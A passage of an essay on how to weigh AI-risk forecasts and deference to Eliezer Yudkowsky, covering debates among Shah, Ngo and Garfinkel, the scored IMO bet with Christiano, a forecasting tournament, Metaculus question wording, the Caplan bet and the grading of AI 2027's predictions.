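Shah thought Ngo's position suited researchers, who need new ideas, better than people who have to make decisions now. A funder deciding whether to move nearly all biosecurity money into AI, for example, needs probabilities. Ngo replied that few decisions are that sensitive to exact probabilities. If Yudkowsky is 90% confident of something when he should be 45% confident, he will do badly on a scoring rule, but a factor of two seldom changes a grant decision in a field this uncertain.

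Shah thought the real gaps between his and Yudkowsky's views of how valuable different work was were several orders of magnitude. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. On that figure, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in only one world in 10,000. On Shah's own figure of below 50%, it matters in more than half. He thought their estimates of how useful a typical set of alignment papers was to a beginner would differ by a factor of more than fifty. For a hypothetical organisation devoted to Yudkowsky's health problems and project management, he thought they would differ by four to five orders of magnitude. Other participants doubted the 99.99%, and one guessed that Yudkowsky's actual view was around 95%, which would shrink the biosecurity gap to about tenfold.

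Ngo answered with a calculation about the hypothetical organisation. Suppose its value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Yudkowsky gives them 90%, and Ngo and every other safety researcher give them 10%. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight will use about 0.1. Someone else halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives the result 30% of the weight:

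0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference. Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Under this method, if one person is 70% sure of the case for deworming children and another is 50% sure, their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.4, however much good they think deworming would do.

Shah's largest figures compare adopting Yudkowsky's view outright with ignoring it, and partial deference gives different results. If a funder who starts with a 50% chance of doom gives three-tenths of the weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99%, her estimate of the chance of survival falls from 50% to 35%, and biosecurity loses less than a third of its value. Ngo is right about that case. The result changes when Yudkowsky's figure is the larger one. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk by ten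 percentage points with better health and management, and that the rest of the field could cut it by at most 0.01 percentage points. Giving the first figure even a tenth of the weight adds a full percentage point, a hundred times the most that Yudkowsky supposedly expected from everyone else. Giving his view even a little weight can therefore greatly change the estimated value of projects like that.

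Ngo's solution, which he developed in July, was to stop averaging probabilities. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) illustrates the problem with averaging through the example of a student considering MIT. One adviser gives her a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there if she does, while another says 5% and 90%. Their estimates of the chance that she will get in and be happy are therefore 9% and 4.5%. But averaging their answers to each question separately gives 47.5% and 50%, which multiply to about 24%. This is far higher than either adviser's estimate, and both would have told her not to put much effort into applying.

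Ngo proposed working out what one should do under each worldview, then giving each worldview influence in proportion to how much one trusts it. This works like a parliament in which delegates for each worldview concede on matters they care little about in return for control over those they care about most. When the decision is how to spend money, one can simply give each worldview a share of the budget. Overconfidence does less harm under this approach, because a person who is too sure of everything may still rank the options correctly.

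Shah accepted that this was a reasonable model, but pointed out that someone still has to set the shares. Cutting Yudkowsky's from 0.5 to 0.3 would move a fifth of the budget, and Garfinkel's evidence bears on that choice. Ngo wanted to set the shares by how good a person's past advice had been. Shah agreed that this was the most relevant measure, rating it 7 out of 10 for relevance but only 1 out of 10 for ease of assessment. He rated stated beliefs 3 for relevance and 5 for ease. The scheme also doesn't much help a newcomer who wants to know how worried to be, because she has no budget to divide.

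### Other posts on deference that year

Garfinkel joined a discussion that had been going on all spring. Two weeks before his post, Joey (2022) had argued in *Deference Culture in EA* that the right amount of deference depends on how much a person knows. A new donor with little time should follow a good charity evaluator, while someone with years in the movement should investigate the big questions themselves. Kokotajlo replied that effective altruists might just be more open about deferring than other people, but he wanted them to defer less, especially on AI timelines. Stefan Schubert thought many effective altruists deferred too little, because people tend to overrate their own beliefs.

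Schubert favoured giving other people's beliefs the same weight as one's own. The commenter Emrik showed that this can go wrong when people have seen different evidence. Suppose two equally sensible people both start at 10%, and separate evidence moves one to 50% and the other to 30%. Averaging gives 40%, but combining the evidence gives about 79%, because both pieces raised the probability. If the second person had only been repeating the first, combining their views would count the same evidence twice. *Dangers of deference*, a post from September 2022, warns against this kind of double-counting. It adds that a borrowed opinion comes without the reasons behind it, so the borrower cannot revise it properly when new evidence arrives. This applies to readers who took their probability of doom from "Death with Dignity".

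### What Garfinkel withdrew

Garfinkel posted a long comment on what he thought he had got right and wrong. He believed that Yudkowsky's misses at least cancelled out the reasons to give him extra weight, which were his long study of the subject and his part in originating the arguments. But he now thought the post had done little to support this, its central claim. He wrote that he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are. He also thought he might drop the coherence example.

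Garfinkel stood by the charge that Yudkowsky's record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". He still thought that deference was shaping people's views, since "Death with Dignity" had caused a great stir without any significant new arguments. Bensinger objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the months before "Death with Dignity". Another commenter doubted that many readers had finished reading these conversations, because they were very long and had no summaries.

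Garfinkel's charge of overconfidence is better supported than his thesis about deference. Several of Yudkowsky's defenders conceded the charge, and the two early failed forecasts are consistent with it. But the thesis also depends on how Yudkowsky compares with other people who have thought about AI risk, and Garfinkel did not examine anyone else's record.

### Whether the two critics used the same standard

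*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* sets four requirements for a forecasting record, and under them informal predictions cannot make a record, good or bad. Garfinkel used informal predictions as evidence of a particular bias. When Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's post on Twitter, Bensinger accused Jotto999 of inconsistency for refusing to let Yudkowsky call his informal successes a track record, then sharing a post that called Yudkowsky's informal failures one. Bensinger also found the strict definition odd, since it would exclude from Linus Pauling's track record both his achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C.

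Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's examples were not a forecasting record either. But when someone with no scores suggests that he has anticipated events well, critics may point to his statements that look wrong. Otherwise nobody could question any pundit, because almost none of them can be scored. Jotto999 regarded evidence as a spectrum, with bets weaker than Metaculus forecasts but better than nothing. Jotto999 had left Yudkowsky's lost bets out of the post to keep it focused.

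Bensinger called this a much more defensible position and said the debate should have started there. The reply answers the charge, because it takes less evidence to cast doubt on a boast than to establish a record. But if unscored failures count as evidence, Jotto999 must also count unscored successes, such as Yudkowsky's early judgment that AGI would matter.

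## What happened when AI predictions were scored

In their November 2021 argument, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement they could score. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six hard problems each year for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They disagreed about the probability that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a probability of 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Yudkowsky had first given that number for a stricter challenge, which required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest. He thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and stood by 16% for the ability alone.

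In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

### What the Olympiad bet was worth

Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit each outcome should earn. The credit, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities for that outcome. One bit means that the result favours one forecaster by two to one.

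If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Yudkowsky stood to gain nearly eight times what he could lose, but he thought he would probably lose. He could expect to come out about 0.05 bits ahead based on his own 16% forecast, and Christiano about 0.04 bits ahead based on his own 8%, so neither could expect to prove much with one question.

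Christiano at first suggested that observers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if an AI won gold. A commenter thought this was far too strong and would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved the suggestion to a footnote. The bet mainly compared two quick guesses, since each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most.

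Both guesses also scored badly. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). Another commenter had said 30%, and could explain it only as an intuition that the problem would be easier than people thought. By Christiano's formula, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Someone else in the thread believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. If so, Yudkowsky won by leaning towards a common opinion in the field, which is weaker evidence of special insight than winning with an unusual opinion would have been.

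Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the Olympiad because they could not find anything better. Yudkowsky had named several outcomes that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end was close, when winning would be little use to him. The Olympiad question would at least resolve soon enough for winning to matter, but it had little to do with their main dispute. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so Christiano had no trend to extrapolate, and a surprise there would not show that progress comes in sudden jumps in fields where many people have invested.

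Even if a gold was weak evidence about which of the two people forecasts AI better, it could still be important evidence about AI itself. Christiano said beforehand that if it happened, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, from 25% to around 40%. He also expected his probability of a very fast takeoff to rise from 30% to perhaps 50%.

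The research group Epoch AI doubted that the medal revealed much new about AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved five problems rated 25 or below and missed the other, which was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had included five problems that easy. Google's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and a later Google model had solved one rated 30, from an American contest, in May 2025. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, because each model could submit only once and still produced five proofs without a logical gap.

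Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI with four contests to try would probably get at least one easy set of problems, and that this chance made up most of his probability of a gold. He separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. Under the rule he had set, that was the sixth problem in 2025, and neither model solved it. Yudkowsky still won, but a slightly harder set of problems in July 2025 could have given the credit to Christiano, with the same models and the same understanding of AI on both sides.

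### A tournament with 169 forecasters

Jotto999 had argued that anyone who did better than chance on thirty-year AI questions would more likely come from a group that was well calibrated on three-year ones. Testing this takes many forecasters and many questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022, during the debate over Yudkowsky. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

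By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. The experts' figure was close to Christiano's, and Yudkowsky's 16% was better than either group's. If the terms were similar enough to compare, Christiano's formula would give Yudkowsky 2.8 bits over the superforecasters, a far better result for him than the bet itself.

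The superforecasters, who had the kind of record that Jotto999 wanted from Yudkowsky, also underestimated AI progress on other questions. Three of these were about language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across these three questions and the one about the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

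But experts had no overall advantage, because they tended to expect more change than superforecasters did, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters said 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

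### Whether short-range accuracy identifies the right pessimists

The institute then sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' earlier forecasts of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and level of concern were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result doesn't refute Jotto999, whose argument was about accuracy on long-range questions, because the institute could compare only people's opinions on those questions. Good short-range forecasters may still prove more accurate on them, even if they currently disagree. But the result limits what anyone could have learned from the public Metaculus profile that Jotto999 wanted. If Yudkowsky had opened one and done well, a newcomer would have had good reason to trust him on the next year's AI news, but in this sample short-range accuracy was not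 associated with any particular view about extinction.

People who disagree about extinction often agree about the next few years, and scoring them on questions where they gave similar answers cannot show who is right where they differ. A commenter on the institute's announcement quoted its finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano had run into the same problem when they looked for bets.

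The sample was also small, with only 38 questions, and only some were about AI. Many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so a cautious forecaster could score well without being good at anticipating sudden changes. Commenters noted that about half of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually open to arguments about catastrophe.

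Long-range estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, respondents who were asked to state extinction risks as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave figures six orders of magnitude lower than those asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this.

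The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would test Jotto999's argument directly. One of the 2030 questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A similar problem has come up with AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

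### The wording of "weakly general AI"

Scores also depend on somebody writing a question whose answer will still mean something years later. The question behind Yudkowsky's remarks about Metaculus was *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). Under its rules, one AI system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, by convincing judges in a text conversation that it is human;
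- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the level of a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

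The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem. This requirement excludes four separate programs joined together.

Several of these conditions are now outdated. The Loebner Prize has lapsed, and in March 2025 Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The limit on SAT papers in the training data is hard to check, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and seldom publish a full list of it. A model could answer every SAT question correctly and still break this rule. AI companies also have little commercial reason to make their main models learn a game from 1984. Since one system has to meet every condition, the date could depend on the test that developers care about least.

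The Metaculus forecast has moved a long way. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), on Astral Codex Ten, reported a prediction of 2036. David Johnston, the forecaster who changed his estimate after Gato, recalled that the community forecast was 2042 before Gato was announced. The date then moved about a decade closer in two steps, in April and May 2022. By July 2025, the median was 2 May 2027. Yudkowsky had asked what the forecast would look like in three years, and close to that mark the date had moved earlier, as he had implied it would.

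After that the median barely moved, going from 17 October 2027 in October 2025 to 3 September 2027 a year later, when the Metaculus question was still open. The middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. During the same twelve months, the median on a more demanding Metaculus question about "general" AI moved earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. If forecasters had become more optimistic about AI's abilities, the median on the easier question should have moved as well. It may have barely changed because they were now predicting when someone would bother to demonstrate all four feats in one system and convince the judges, rather than when AI would be good enough.

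### Betting on the end of the world

A bet with clear terms can still show little about what the bettors believe. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms that Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan had a perfect public betting record, and Yudkowsky asked him to mention that the aim was to use Caplan's gift for winning bets to save the world.

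This looks like a bet at even odds, as though Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 at least 50% likely. But the payment up front makes it a loan that he need not repay if the world ends. Suppose *p* is his probability of doom and *r* is the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he could otherwise borrow or save. He breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³ = 100

With no interest, that gives *p* = 50%. At 2% interest it gives about 35%, and at 5.5% it gives almost zero, because money doubles in thirteen years at that rate. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 6% would benefit from taking Caplan's money even if he were sure the world would survive. Caplan saw this and said the bet was mainly about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

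The bet also can't show whether someone's probability is 60% or 99%, since they would accept it at either. Caplan would have had to ask for about $10,000 back instead of $200, ignoring interest, to make someone at 99% hesitate. He would then have had to trust that someone who expected the world to end would keep that much money available. The actual sums were also too small to matter much to either of them. Winning or losing in public probably mattered more, and that gives people reasons to accept or refuse a bet that are unrelated to their probabilities.

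### Using several narrow questions

Jotto999 proposed testing vague claims with a basket of narrow questions, each capturing part of the claim. Someone who thinks AI is about to transform research could forecast its scores on programming tests, the revenue of AI companies and the share of research tasks it completes unaided. Each measure has its own flaws, since developers may train specifically for a test, for instance, or sell a lot of AI that does little for research. But if the forecasts are right on most of the questions, that success is less likely to be due to one badly worded question.

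Suppose an optimist gives each of five such questions a 60% chance of a "yes" and a sceptic gives each 30%. If four resolve "yes" and the questions are independent, the optimist scores 3.2 bits more than the sceptic, over three times what Yudkowsky got from the Olympiad. To keep the questions close to independent, the forecasters need to choose measures that could plausibly be met without the others. The four tests for weakly general AI would have been more useful as separate questions, since Metaculus could have scored each one when it was met.

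A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, worked in this way. It collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results in 2026:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
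| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI test scores well, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Another question became unanswerable when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it rated.

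These forecasters were closer to Yudkowsky's outlook than the tournament's superforecasters were. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The half who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The survey covered only one year, so it is an even weaker test of long-range judgment than the tournament was.

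Kokotajlo, who had defended parts of Yudkowsky's record in 2022, later helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed the first year of its own scenario. For each numerical prediction, it divided actual progress by predicted progress. A value of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The individual results are published, so readers can check them.

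Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. The 65% figure is an average by category, which they chose because they thought computing power should not count for too much. A plain average of all fifteen predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. By mid-2026 they had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, after dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

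AI Futures Project also used the pace to adjust its dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The group calculated that at 65% of the predicted speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power and staff slows. The calculation assumes that a pace measured on programming tests and revenue will also hold once AI does the research itself, the stage Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed about most.
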